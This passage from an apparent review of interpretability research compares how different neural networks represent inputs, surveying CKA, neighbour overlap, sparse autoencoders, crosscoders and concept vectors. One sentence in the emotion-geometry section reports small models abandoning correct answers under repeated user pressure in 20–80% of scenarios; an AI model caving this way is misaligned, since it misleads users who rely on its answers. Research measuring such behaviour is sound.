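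Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. In a large collection, the nearest image to a photograph of a car may show another car in the same pose, while the nearest caption names the same model of car in any pose. The overlap between the models' nearest neighbours was stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, grew with the collection, but 1% of 15 million images is 150,000, which is too many to test fine detail. Pairs of models for the same kind of data kept their overlap as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent, stronger language models no longer matched vision models better than weaker ones did.

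You, Jang and colleagues (2026) raised a different objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so a difference between their results could come from either property. They introduced a global score that ignores distances by measuring the share of links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. After calibration, the score still rose with model capacity, so You and colleagues argue that networks converge globally as well as locally, but on relationships rather than distances.

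When they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, the trend weakened and eventually flattened. But at the strictest setting, a link whose normalised length differs by 1% between the networks counts for essentially nothing, so almost any two separately trained networks would fail. At the middle setting, such a link counts for 37% of its full weight.

### A lattice of criteria

The reply *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) argues that these studies disagree partly because they test claims of different strength. It arranges the tests in a lattice, an ordering in which some tests imply others and some pairs are independent. The table shows a simplified version.

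| What has to agree | Where the four studies use it |
|---|---|
| All distances | The claim of Huh and colleagues |
| All distances, up to a common scale | CKA in the work of Gröger and colleagues |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | Not tested directly |
| The links of the minimum spanning tree | You and colleagues |
| Each input's nearest neighbours | The evidence of Huh and colleagues; also Gröger and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues |

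Exact agreement on any of the top three rows implies agreement on every row below it, but neither of the last two rows implies the other. The Platonic claim is therefore about the strongest form of agreement, though its main evidence is for one of the weakest.

Spanning trees and nearest neighbours overlap more in practice than in the lattice. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In 136 vision–language pairs, Shi, Han and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared. The other links matched more often than chance, but there was no established trend with model size. The tree score is therefore only weak evidence of global convergence.

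They also say that a change of scale explains at least part of the collapse Koepke and colleagues found, because a fixed k covers shorter distances in a larger collection. But some pairs of networks agree better than others at those shorter distances. When Shi, Han and colleagues enlarged an image collection 64-fold, the overlap between vision and language models fell to about 9% of its original value. Pairs of vision models kept roughly 40% of their overlap, and copies of the language model Pythia-410M with different seeds kept nearly all of it. Networks that differed only in seed therefore agreed even on the fine arrangement of the inputs, while networks trained on different kinds of data agreed mainly on the coarse arrangement.

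### Calibrating a maximum can reverse a trend

The most direct challenge to the Aristotelian hypothesis concerns the calibration. The chance level of CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary substantially. For layers with effective dimensions p and q compared on n inputs, Shi, Han and colleagues give the exact average over shuffles as √(pq)/(n − 1). Two layers with an effective dimension of 50 would score about 0.05 by chance on 1,024 inputs, however wide they are.

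Different layers therefore have different chance levels, and the shuffled maximum tends to come from the layers where chance is highest, which may not be the layers that actually match best. Suppose a small language model has a best CKA of 0.5 and a larger one has 0.6. The chance level is 0.1 at the best-matching layers of both models, and no higher at any other layer of the small one, but the larger one also has a poorly matching layer with a chance level of 0.35. Calibrating the maximum gives 0.44 for the small model and 0.38 for the larger one, while calibrating the best-matching layers alone gives 0.44 and 0.56.

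To test this in real models, Shi, Han and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the best CKA and model size in four families of language models:

| Family | Raw CKA | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the highest chance level of any layer pair. The trend remained in Pythia because its raw scores rose faster than the threshold. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the language model, the trend kept its sign after calibration in every family. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

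The reply does not restore the Platonic hypothesis. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend, and larger models were also deeper and wider. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum still reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activation values before scaling each vector to length 1, and the clipping also affected the results. Without it, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer reversed on both scores, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, the more robust score.

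### What training fixes

Shi, Han and colleagues also trained their own networks to see which kinds of agreement recur across runs. They began with linear autoencoders, which compress their input with one matrix and rebuild it with another. This design allows shears like the one in the opening section.

With ordinary gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs at each finite training-set size matched in neighbours, distances or CKA within the chosen tolerances. Another 500 pairs trained on the exact data distribution instead of a sample also failed to match, so more data would not have helped. With weight decay or very small starting weights, runs matched reliably on all three measures from 4,096 training examples onward. This agrees with the earlier theorems on linear networks, in which a preference for small weights also determined the geometry.

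The result carried over only partly to non-linear image classifiers. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed on distances and neighbours in the layer tested. Without weight decay, the pairs still agreed on neighbours, which the researchers had not expected.

A change of training objective had a different effect. In a small theoretical model, two learners saw the same kind of paired data but minimised different contrastive losses, which pull matching items together and push others apart. In the limit of unlimited data, a squared distance D in one becomes

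2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

in the other, where t is a setting of the loss called the temperature. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73, so their order remains but the larger is no longer twice the smaller. In simulations, 94 of 96 pairs agreed on the complete order of distances among eight test inputs after about 17 billion examples each. Their relative distances still differed at the largest sample size.

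Two networks can therefore share every neighbourhood and have a CKA below 1 even though both have learned the same relationships perfectly. This does not seem to explain the gap between real vision and language models. In the typical pair, relating the two models' squared distances by any increasing curve, rather than a straight line, explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy, so the models differ mostly in which distances are larger.

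### Untrained networks

Shuffling tests whether two networks' arrangements are related, but not whether training created the relationship. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models with randomly initialised versions of the same models, using 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the shared architecture and that training makes models less similar.

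These are raw scores, and model width could explain much of them. Models of these sizes have roughly 1,500 to 5,000 dimensions, so even unrelated isotropic representations would have a CKA between 0.66 and 0.86 on 800 inputs. If training concentrates activations in fewer directions, this chance level would fall, and CKA could fall with it even if the models were no less alike. Neighbour overlap is harder to explain this way, because with five neighbours it was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones, while chance is below 0.01.

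Untrained networks can agree because their activations still depend on the text. Two problems that share many words may produce similar activations even with random weights. Shuffling destroys both this agreement and any learned agreement, so a calibrated score includes both. The same control had the opposite result for SAEs on GPT-2, but that experiment compared two dictionaries for one network rather than the arrangement of inputs in two networks.

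Similarity also differed greatly between layers, which the averages do not show. In trained models, CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a linear probe could predict whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the later ones. The earlier layers were about as similar as untrained networks, so most of the divergence was in the later layers. The comparison does not rule out convergence with scale, because Usama and Chang did not test whether the similarity between trained models, relative to their untrained versions, increases with model size.

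### What the networks might be converging on

Huh and colleagues suggest that representations converge on a table of co-occurrences. Under idealised conditions, a contrastive learner makes the dot product of two items' representations equal, up to a constant, to the logarithm of the ratio between how often the items occur together and how often they would by chance. This resembles the explanation for the circle of months. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) object that images and text may have different co-occurrences, that a few thousand dimensions may be too few to reproduce such a table, and that it is unclear why the argument should apply to language models.

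They propose that networks converge on which attributes each object has. Their model is the linear representation hypothesis plus noise, with attributes as the features. The list of attributes depends only on the input, while the directions, strengths and noise differ between networks. Inputs that share many attributes are then neighbours in every good network, although the exact distances vary. This would produce the pattern that Gröger and colleagues found, and it would mean that the networks agree because they share features.

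Their proof requires the number of active attributes times the largest overlap between attribute directions to be at most about 1. Real dictionaries probably don't meet this condition. Among 16,384 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.09, so with 32 active attributes the product is nearly 3. The conclusion can still hold for typical inputs, as in the example at the start of this section, because most overlaps are much smaller and their effects partly cancel.

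Bangachev and colleagues support the model with experiments on 30 representations from vision, language and multimodal models. Neighbour overlap was usually higher for SAE codes than for the original activations, especially between images and text. Agreement between networks was also higher for common words than for rare ones, even among only single-token words or words of a single part of speech. The drop in agreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as it would be if representations of rare words were noisier because networks learned them from fewer examples.

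The model also offers a different explanation for the effect of width. Features overlap less in wider networks, so interference distorts the similarities between inputs less. The resulting increase in agreement would be real, and calibration should not remove it. The SAE dictionaries did have smaller overlaps in wider networks, but random directions would also overlap less as width increases.

Even a perfect match between two networks would not establish what their activations represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If dogs usually cause an internal state but a horse in poor light sometimes does too, correlation alone cannot determine whether the state means "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". Landau and Keren argue that an answer requires studying how the rest of the network uses the state. Usama and Chang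 ran a limited test of this kind. A probe trained on one model to predict whether its answers were correct had 66% accuracy on other models, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probes used changed 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers, depending on which problems the researchers included.

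## Comparing dictionaries across language models

Pairing individual features from two networks and then comparing the distances among the paired features tests shared geometry more directly than comparing how the networks arrange their inputs. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) did this with the SAE dictionaries of several pairs of language models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They expected many features to have no counterpart, but proposed that those with one are arranged alike, so that a transformation such as a rotation would turn one arrangement into the other.

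### Pairing features by their activations

Lan and colleagues ran the same text through both models in each comparison, using 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 22,500 for the Gemma models, and recorded each SAE feature's activation on every token. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had used such correlations in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) to match features between two one-layer transformers. The method requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so Lan and colleagues compared only models that share a tokenizer.

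Every feature gets a partner this way, whether or not a good one exists. Lan and colleagues therefore discarded a pair if:

- punctuation, spaces, line breaks or special markers were among the tokens that activated it most;
- the two features had no token in common among their five strongest activations;
- another feature had the same partner;
- the correlation was below 0.1.

The filters usually kept 10–30% of the pairs. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, for example, 4,796 of 32,768 remained. The filters do not use the decoder vectors, so they do not guarantee a similar geometry. But they limit the result to features that both SAEs found and favour features tied to particular words.

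### What SVCCA and RSA compare

Lan and colleagues next put the decoder vectors into two tables, each with one row per pair and one column per dimension of the model. They compared the tables in two ways. The first was RSA, which they applied to the distances between rows, using a rank correlation that depends only on the order of the distances.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) compares the tables without using distances between rows. It first keeps only the directions along which each model's decoder vectors vary most. It then finds the pair of directions, one in each model, along which the features' positions correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of these correlations.

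Applying any invertible linear map to the directions that SVCCA keeps doesn't change its score, even if the map changes the angles, as the shear in the opening section did. So unlike a high RSA score, a high SVCCA score is not evidence that the angles agree.

### High SVCCA, low RSA

The table shows three of the comparisons.

| Models and layers | Pairs kept | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, layer 12 | about 50% | 0.84 | 0.25 |
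| Gemma-2-2B, layer 11, and Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 10–30% | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 7% | 0.30 | – |

When Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs in the two Gemma comparisons, SVCCA fell to about 0.01 and RSA to about 0.0004, so chance cannot explain the original scores. Scores were generally highest between middle layers, and the first layer of each model resembled no layer of the other.

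An RSA of 0.195 is still small. The order of the distances in one model accounts for only about 4% of the variation in their order in the other. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is weaker by this measure, and they base their conclusion that feature spaces are highly similar mainly on SVCCA.

Most pairs of features are unrelated, so the RSA could be low even if the models arrange related features similarly. Suppose each overlap is the sum of a part that both models share and an independent random part. Random overlaps are typically about 0.021 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.017 in Gemma-2-9B. A shared part with a typical size of only 0.009 would then give a correlation of about 0.2. The low score could therefore reflect weak but real agreement, largely hidden by interference between unrelated features. Toy networks with different seeds do not share this interference either.

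Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than training a new one does, yet the RSA between Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version was only 0.25. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from the SAEs, which can learn different dictionaries even for the same network. The Llama result also fits this explanation, since those models are closely related but their SAEs differed in type and size.

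### Emotions, countries and months

Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features related to one subject. They identified each group by searching the features' strongest activations for keywords such as "joy". The Pythia columns compare layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and the Gemma column compares layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Group | Features (Pythia) | SVCCA (Pythia) | RSA (Pythia) | SVCCA (Gemma) |
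|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Month names | 32 | – | 0.76 | – |

All but one of these scores were significantly higher than the scores for shuffled pairs at the 5% level. The exception is the country group in Gemma, with a p-value of 0.07. That group contained only 21 features, so this is weak evidence that the models arrange countries differently. In Pythia, countries had the second-highest SVCCA score but one of the lowest RSA scores, so the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about a group.

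The shuffled scores suggest that SVCCA kept only one direction from each model. If so, each shuffled score would be the correlation between two unrelated lists of n numbers, which has an average size of about 0.8/√n. That is 0.05 for 228 features, 0.12 for 46 and 0.16 for 24, and the shuffled scores for the Pythia groups of those sizes were 0.05, 0.12 and 0.15. With two directions, the shuffled score for 24 features would be about 0.24. If SVCCA did keep only one direction, the score of 0.83 for emotions means that 24 features have similar positions along one leading direction in each model, which is much weaker than agreement between whole subspaces.

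The month names have by far the highest RSA. We would expect a high score if both models arranged the months in a circle, but other arrangements could also produce one. If the features formed two equal clusters with the same members in both models, RSA would be about 0.75 even if all the finer distances were unrelated. With 32 features for 12 months, such a split is possible, for example between months in dates and months in ordinary prose.

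### A control with random weights

Lan and colleagues tested whether the similarity came from the text alone. They trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights everywhere except its embeddings, then compared them with SAEs for the trained model. Only about 1% of the pairs passed the filters, and both scores were very low. Fitting SAEs to activations from the same text is therefore not enough to produce the similarity.

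This control has two weaknesses. First, its SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the published Pythia SAEs. Even on the trained Pythia-70M, two such SAEs that Lan and colleagues trained with different seeds agreed poorly, with an average SVCCA score of only 0.38 at matching layers. Second, the control compares an untrained network with a trained one. Comparing two untrained networks, as Usama and Chang did for whole representations, would show how much agreement the text and the architecture produce without training.

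The models compared were also closely related. The two Pythia models were trained on the same text, and the other comparisons were all within one company's family of models. The scores therefore cannot separate the effects of shared data from a more general tendency of language models.

### Matching features between a Transformer and a Mamba model

Matching individual features is a weaker test, because the features only have to be active on the same tokens. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention and instead carries information forward in a running state. Both models have 768 dimensions, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same collection of text, so the comparison isolates the effect of architecture fairly well.

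Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 entries on each layer of Pythia-160M and Mamba. For each Pythia feature, they found the highest correlation over a million tokens with any feature in any Mamba layer. They then repeated the search with a second Pythia-160M, trained from a different seed, and with a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia.

| Pythia-160M features compared with | Mean best correlation |
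|---|---|
| New SAEs for the same model | 0.806 |
| SAEs for a retrained Pythia-160M | 0.725 |
| SAEs for Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
| Random features with the same sparsity | below 0.2 |

Changing the architecture lowered the mean score by only 0.04 beyond the effect of retraining the model, whereas retraining the SAE alone lowered it by 0.19 from a perfect score. The true effect of changing the architecture may be slightly larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, and a larger pool of candidates tends to contain a better match. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. For example, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually had its best match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

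Simple features matched best. More than a quarter of the Pythia features had a Mamba partner with a correlation above 0.95, and features with correlations near 1 typically responded to a single word, suffix or punctuation mark. Features for broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues point out that two such features can respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most, so a moderate correlation does not prove that a feature is specific to one architecture. They could not identify any architecture-specific features.

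The many simple matches also weaken the evidence that universality is learned. Two features that are active whenever the token "in" appears will correlate almost perfectly in any pair of models that read the same text. Lan and colleagues note that SAEs for untrained transformers also tend to find features for single tokens. Wang and colleagues used random features as their baseline, rather than features from SAEs for an untrained Mamba, so the baseline does not show how many matches depend on training.

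High correlations would not establish a shared geometry in any case, because networks can share features without sharing the angles between them.

### One dictionary with several decoders

Separately trained SAEs can divide up the same activations differently, which makes matching difficult. An alternative is to train one dictionary for several models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which produces a single list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, … from the activations of several layers or models. With two models, A and B, it rebuilds each model's activations from the same list but with separate decoder vectors:

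rebuilt A = bᴬ + f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + …

rebuilt B = bᴮ + f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + …

Training minimises the sum of the two reconstruction errors, subject to a sparsity rule. Entry 1 stands for the same feature in both models because it uses the same strength f₁, but the angle between d₁ᴬ and d₂ᴬ can differ from the angle between d₁ᴮ and d₂ᴮ. If two features are perpendicular in model A and 45° apart in model B, a crosscoder can still reconstruct both models' activations perfectly. It therefore identifies shared features but doesn't show whether the models also share the relations between them.

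This freedom matters even within one model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all 18 layers of a model and found that most features changed direction substantially from layer to layer, although less than they would by chance.

Researchers usually classify a crosscoder feature by the lengths of its decoder vectors. They treat it as specific to model A if A's vector is much longer than model B's, and as shared if the lengths are similar. Some also compare the vectors' directions, which makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned copy because both start from the same coordinates. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that 90% of the shared features in one crosscoder had a cosine above 0.9 between the base model and its chat version, compared with 61% in a crosscoder with a different sparsity rule.

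Comparing features by cosine similarity is misleading when the models were trained separately. Their coordinates are unrelated, so we would expect cosines near zero even if every feature were shared. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a dense model and a mixture of experts on the same text. Many of the features that their crosscoder classified as shared had cosines near zero. They concluded that the crosscoder had overestimated sharing, but the low cosines don't show this. Comparing the two models' Gram matrices would avoid the problem.

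They then forced some of the features to use the same decoder vector in both models. In the resulting crosscoder, 18,940 features counted as shared, 3,226 as specific to the dense model and 910 as specific to the mixture of experts. The forced features had a cosine of about 1 only because the method required it.

### Why training favours shared features

A crosscoder can use only a limited number of entries at a time, and an entry for a feature that both models represent reduces reconstruction error for both models instead of one. Training therefore tends to favour shared features. Training can also combine two different features, one from each model, into a single entry if they tend to be active on the same text.

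Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, showed this bias using artificial data in which they knew which of 2,048 concepts were shared. Every type of crosscoder they tested learned the concepts specific to one model later than the shared ones. They also used a standard crosscoder to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. Even for the 500 features weighted most towards Llama, the Qwen decoder vector made up about 11% of the two decoder vectors' combined length on average. For the 500 weighted most towards Qwen, the Llama vector made up about 17%.

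To remedy this, they reserve some dictionary entries for each model and set the other model's decoder vectors for those entries to zero. On the artificial data, this method recovered more of the concepts specific to one model, but it usually also mislabelled more shared concepts as specific. In the real models, it isolated a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Because the researchers choose how many entries to reserve, the proportion of specific features in such a dictionary does not measure how much two models differ.

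The bias can also go the other way and make a shared feature look specific. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, warns that this can happen when a penalty on the sum of feature strengths shrinks one decoder vector more than another. To guard against this, it trains a null crosscoder and requires the real one to find at least twice as many specific features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that features specific to one model tend to be active more often and to respond to several unrelated things. Counting them therefore gives only a rough estimate of how many distinct concepts one model has and the other lacks.

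### How SharedSAE encourages agreement

Universal SAEs, which Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) first built for vision models, make the sharing more explicit. At each training step, one randomly chosen model produces the feature strengths, and each model's decoder reconstructs its own model's activations from them. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, developed a related method for language models with different tokenizers. They matched stretches of text that the tokenizers split differently, such as "1989" as one token or as "198" and "9", and compared the activations at the end of each stretch.

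A single dictionary of 32,768 entries was trained on four small models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. In half of the training steps, the method rescales the four models' vectors of feature strengths to equal norm, adds them and keeps the 128 entries with the largest totals. Without the rescaling, Gemma's much larger activations would largely determine which entries are kept. In the other half, the method selects the 128 entries using only one randomly chosen model's feature strengths, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available. The loss includes the error in reconstructing each model's activations from its own feature strengths and from those of each other model.

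The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. Ognev and colleagues therefore claim that one dictionary can replace separate ones and that researchers need to describe its features only once.

### Auditing the shared dictionary

Ognev and colleagues tested whether the models really use the entries in the same way, letting each model select its entries alone:

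- **Selection.** On a typical token, all four models selected about 59 of the same entries out of 128, compared with about 3 by chance.
- **Strength.** The median correlation between an entry's strengths in two models was 0.79. When they instead matched separately trained SAEs from different models, the median was only 0.45, and for two SAEs trained on Qwen3 with different seeds it was 0.77.
- **Meaning.** For 90 entries, they generated a description from each model's strongest activations without reference to the other models. All four descriptions named the same concept for 88 of them.

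The correlation of 0.45 that Ognev and colleagues found is lower than the mean of 0.68 that Wang and colleagues found between Mamba and another architecture. Wang and colleagues searched every layer for a match, and their models shared a tokenizer and training text. Ognev and colleagues compared one layer from each of four model families that share neither a tokenizer nor a training recipe. The difference suggests that features match less well when the models' tokenizers and training differ more, although the SAEs and the scoring also differed.

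The audit's main difficulty is that training directly encourages agreement on which entries are selected and how strongly they activate, as Ognev and colleagues acknowledge. In an earlier version of the experiment, they removed the requirement to rebuild each model's activations from the others' feature strengths. The median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the number of an entry's 50 strongest activations shared by all four models fell from 20 to 10. Substantial agreement remained, but training still required each model's activations to be rebuilt from the same selected entries.

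A stronger test froze the dictionary and added Qwen3.5-2B, a model that had not influenced it and that uses a different form of attention in three quarters of its blocks. With only an encoder and decoder trained for the new model, the existing entries explained 97% as much variance as a separate SAE did. The entries' strengths in the new model correlated with their strengths in the original models about as well as the original models correlated with each other. This is good evidence that the new model contains the same information in a form a linear encoder can read. It is weaker evidence that the model's own features divide the information the same way, because an encoder can also learn to read a combination of several features.

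Ognev and colleagues found only 24 entries that responded in a single model, 21 of them in Gemma. This is also weak evidence that the models have few features of their own, because the training objective favours entries that serve several models. Features specific to one model may be part of the variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained.

They also tested the dictionary on Wikipedia, which was not in its training data. The median correlation was 0.72, and they concluded that the sharing comes from the models and not from the shared training text. The experiment shows that the agreement extends beyond the text used to train the dictionary. But the language models may have learned similar features because they were trained on shared text, and ruling that out would require models trained on different text.

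Entries that activate similarly in different models can still affect their outputs differently. When Ognev and colleagues added the same entry's direction to different models, the 30 tokens whose scores rose most had a median overlap of 0.19 between models, compared with 0 for mismatched entries. This overlap probably underestimates the agreement, because one geological feature promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Entries for broad topics such as geology often steered several models' writing towards the same subject, but entries for individual tokens, such as month names, never did.

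The most relevant test of geometry compared the decoder directions on a core of entries that all four models use. RSA was 0.31 and SVCCA was 0.34, compared with 0.00 and 0.17 for shuffled entries. The RSA is higher than Lan and colleagues found between two sizes of Gemma 2, even though these models come from four different families and the loss contains no term that rewards equal angles. However, Costa and Tolooshams found that the overlaps in an SAE's dictionary depend partly on which entries are active together and on how the SAE reads its features. The four decoders here learned from the same selected entries, so some of the agreement in their angles could come from the shared dictionary itself. Training the same kind of dictionary on copies of the four models with random weights would show how much.

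## Relations among concepts in different models

Much of the uncertainty in comparing dictionaries across models comes from having to match their entries or train a shared dictionary. Researchers can avoid both steps by choosing the concepts first and finding a direction for each one in every model. Row 5 in each model's table of directions then represents the same concept by construction.

### Building a direction for a chosen concept

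The usual method is a difference of means. Researchers average a model's activations on texts that express a concept, then subtract its average activations on texts that express the opposite. The table shows invented averages for two models with two-dimensional activations.

| Contrast | Averages in model A | Difference | Averages in model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, dishonest | (5, 2), (1, −1) | (4, 3) | (1, 9), (7, 1) | (−6, 8) |
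| Kind, cruel | (3, 6), (3, 1) | (0, 5) | (−4, 2), (6, 2) | (−10, 0) |
| Arrogant, humble | (6, 1), (3, 5) | (3, −4) | (9, 5), (1, −1) | (8, 6) |

In model A, the cosine between honesty and kindness is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. The cosine is 0 between honesty and arrogance and −0.8 between kindness and arrogance. Model B has the same three cosines, although its honesty vector would be at right angles to model A's if we compared their coordinates directly.

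A concept vector includes every feature whose average strength differs between the two sets of texts, so it may not point in the direction of a single feature. Suppose a network represents kindness and honesty at right angles, but the kind characters in the texts are also more honest than the cruel ones. If the two sets differ by 1 in kindness and by 0.75 in honesty, the kindness vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the honesty direction. The cosine table therefore depends both on how the network arranges its features and on how the texts combine them. If every model is given the same texts, how the texts combine features is the same for all of them.

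### A thousand concepts in three models

The largest comparison of this kind covers 1,036 concepts related to AI safety, such as "admitting error", each paired with an opposite, such as "hiding error". For *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had two language models write 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. Each story was matched with one about the opposite concept that had the same characters and setting. Vectors computed from separate halves of the stories had a cosine similarity of at least 0.994, so sampling noise was very small.

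Scherbakov and colleagues compared the cosines between all 536,130 pairs of 1,036 concepts in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it. At matching relative depths in the middle third of the layers, all three pairs of models agreed strongly, and Qwen and Llama agreed more towards the later of these layers. For each concept, they also took its cosines with the other 1,035 concepts and correlated them across models. The median correlation was 0.987, and about 90% of concepts had correlations above 0.967. The neighbours of procedural concepts differed most, with correlations of 0.868 for "exact closed-form solution" and 0.896 for "working backward from the goal". The correlations for "setting boundaries" and "active listening" were above 0.994.

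These correlations are far higher than those Lan and colleagues found between SAE dictionaries, partly because these concept vectors overlap much more. At layer 25 of Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues measured an effective dimension of 10.3, which implies a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.31. That is about twenty times larger than random overlaps in the model's 4,096 dimensions, so interference between unrelated features would hardly affect the table.

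Most of these overlaps come from a few broad contrasts. Six axes account for 64% of the vectors' total squared length, and the same six appear in all three models. The largest separates good conduct from bad, with "earning trust" near one end and "exploitation" near the other. An axis contributes to the sum of squared cosines in proportion to the square of its share, so these six account for roughly nine-tenths of that sum. If the models shared only these six axes, their tables would still correlate at about 0.9. The median of 0.987 suggests that finer relations also match, but the overall correlation is not a sensitive test of them.

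Even when two models agree on how concepts are related, their vectors for the same concept may affect the output differently. Scherbakov and colleagues listed the 20 words that each vector promoted most in each model. For the same concept, the lists from two models shared only about 3% of their combined words, compared with 0.1% for different concepts.

### Twenty-one emotions in small models

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) studied six model families with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using a base and an instruction-tuned version of each. Jeong gave the models short passages describing 21 emotions, including "neutral". Each emotion's vector was the average last-token activation for its passages, minus the average across all 21 emotions.

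In five of the families, the 210 cosines between pairs of emotions ranked in a similar order. Correlations between the instruction-tuned models ranged from 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 to 0.92 for Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1. Correlations between each family's base and tuned versions ranged from 0.92 to 0.985. Lan and colleagues found far less agreement between the SAE features of a Gemma model and its tuned version, so these results strengthen the suspicion that the SAEs caused much of that disagreement.

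Similar emotion tables did not mean that models behaved similarly. Under repeated pressure from a user, Qwen 2.5 1.5B abandoned correct answers in 80% of scenarios and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 20%, even though their tables correlated at 0.81.

Gemma-3 1B was the exception. Its tuned version correlated with the other families' tuned models at 0.53 to 0.63, but its base version correlated with every other model at only about 0.2. Jeong attributes the low correlations to anisotropy, since in the base version the activations of even unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.997. But subtracting the average emotion vector removes any component that all the activations share, so anisotropy alone does not explain the low correlations. Rounding errors are another possible cause, because with 16-bit numbers the activations became unusable from about layer 12. Jeong points out that rescaling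 the finished table cannot help, because shifting and stretching all its entries leaves the correlation unchanged.

The most important results for universality come from comparing different procedures within one model. Jeong had the models read passages, and also had them write stories about each emotion and took the activations from those stories.

| What changed within one model | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
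|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or writing stories | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Settings of the story-writing procedure | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The cosine tables from two procedures applied to Mistral agreed much less than the tables from Mistral and another model family under one procedure. We would expect this if the tables depended heavily on the texts and on how researchers extract the vectors.

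However, noise could also explain much of it. Jeong generated 50 stories per emotion from five prompts, but set the models to always choose the most likely word. This normally produces the same story each time a prompt is repeated, so there may have been only five different stories per emotion. Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors from two separate sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. Changing the numerical precision can also change the stories a model writes.

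The rows of the table do not isolate single causes either. The layer and the token that supplied the activations also differed in the first comparison. For the second, Jeong describes one condition as 8-bit in the text but 16-bit in a figure, so the effect of the settings may be mixed with the effect of precision.

### Family resemblance in truth directions

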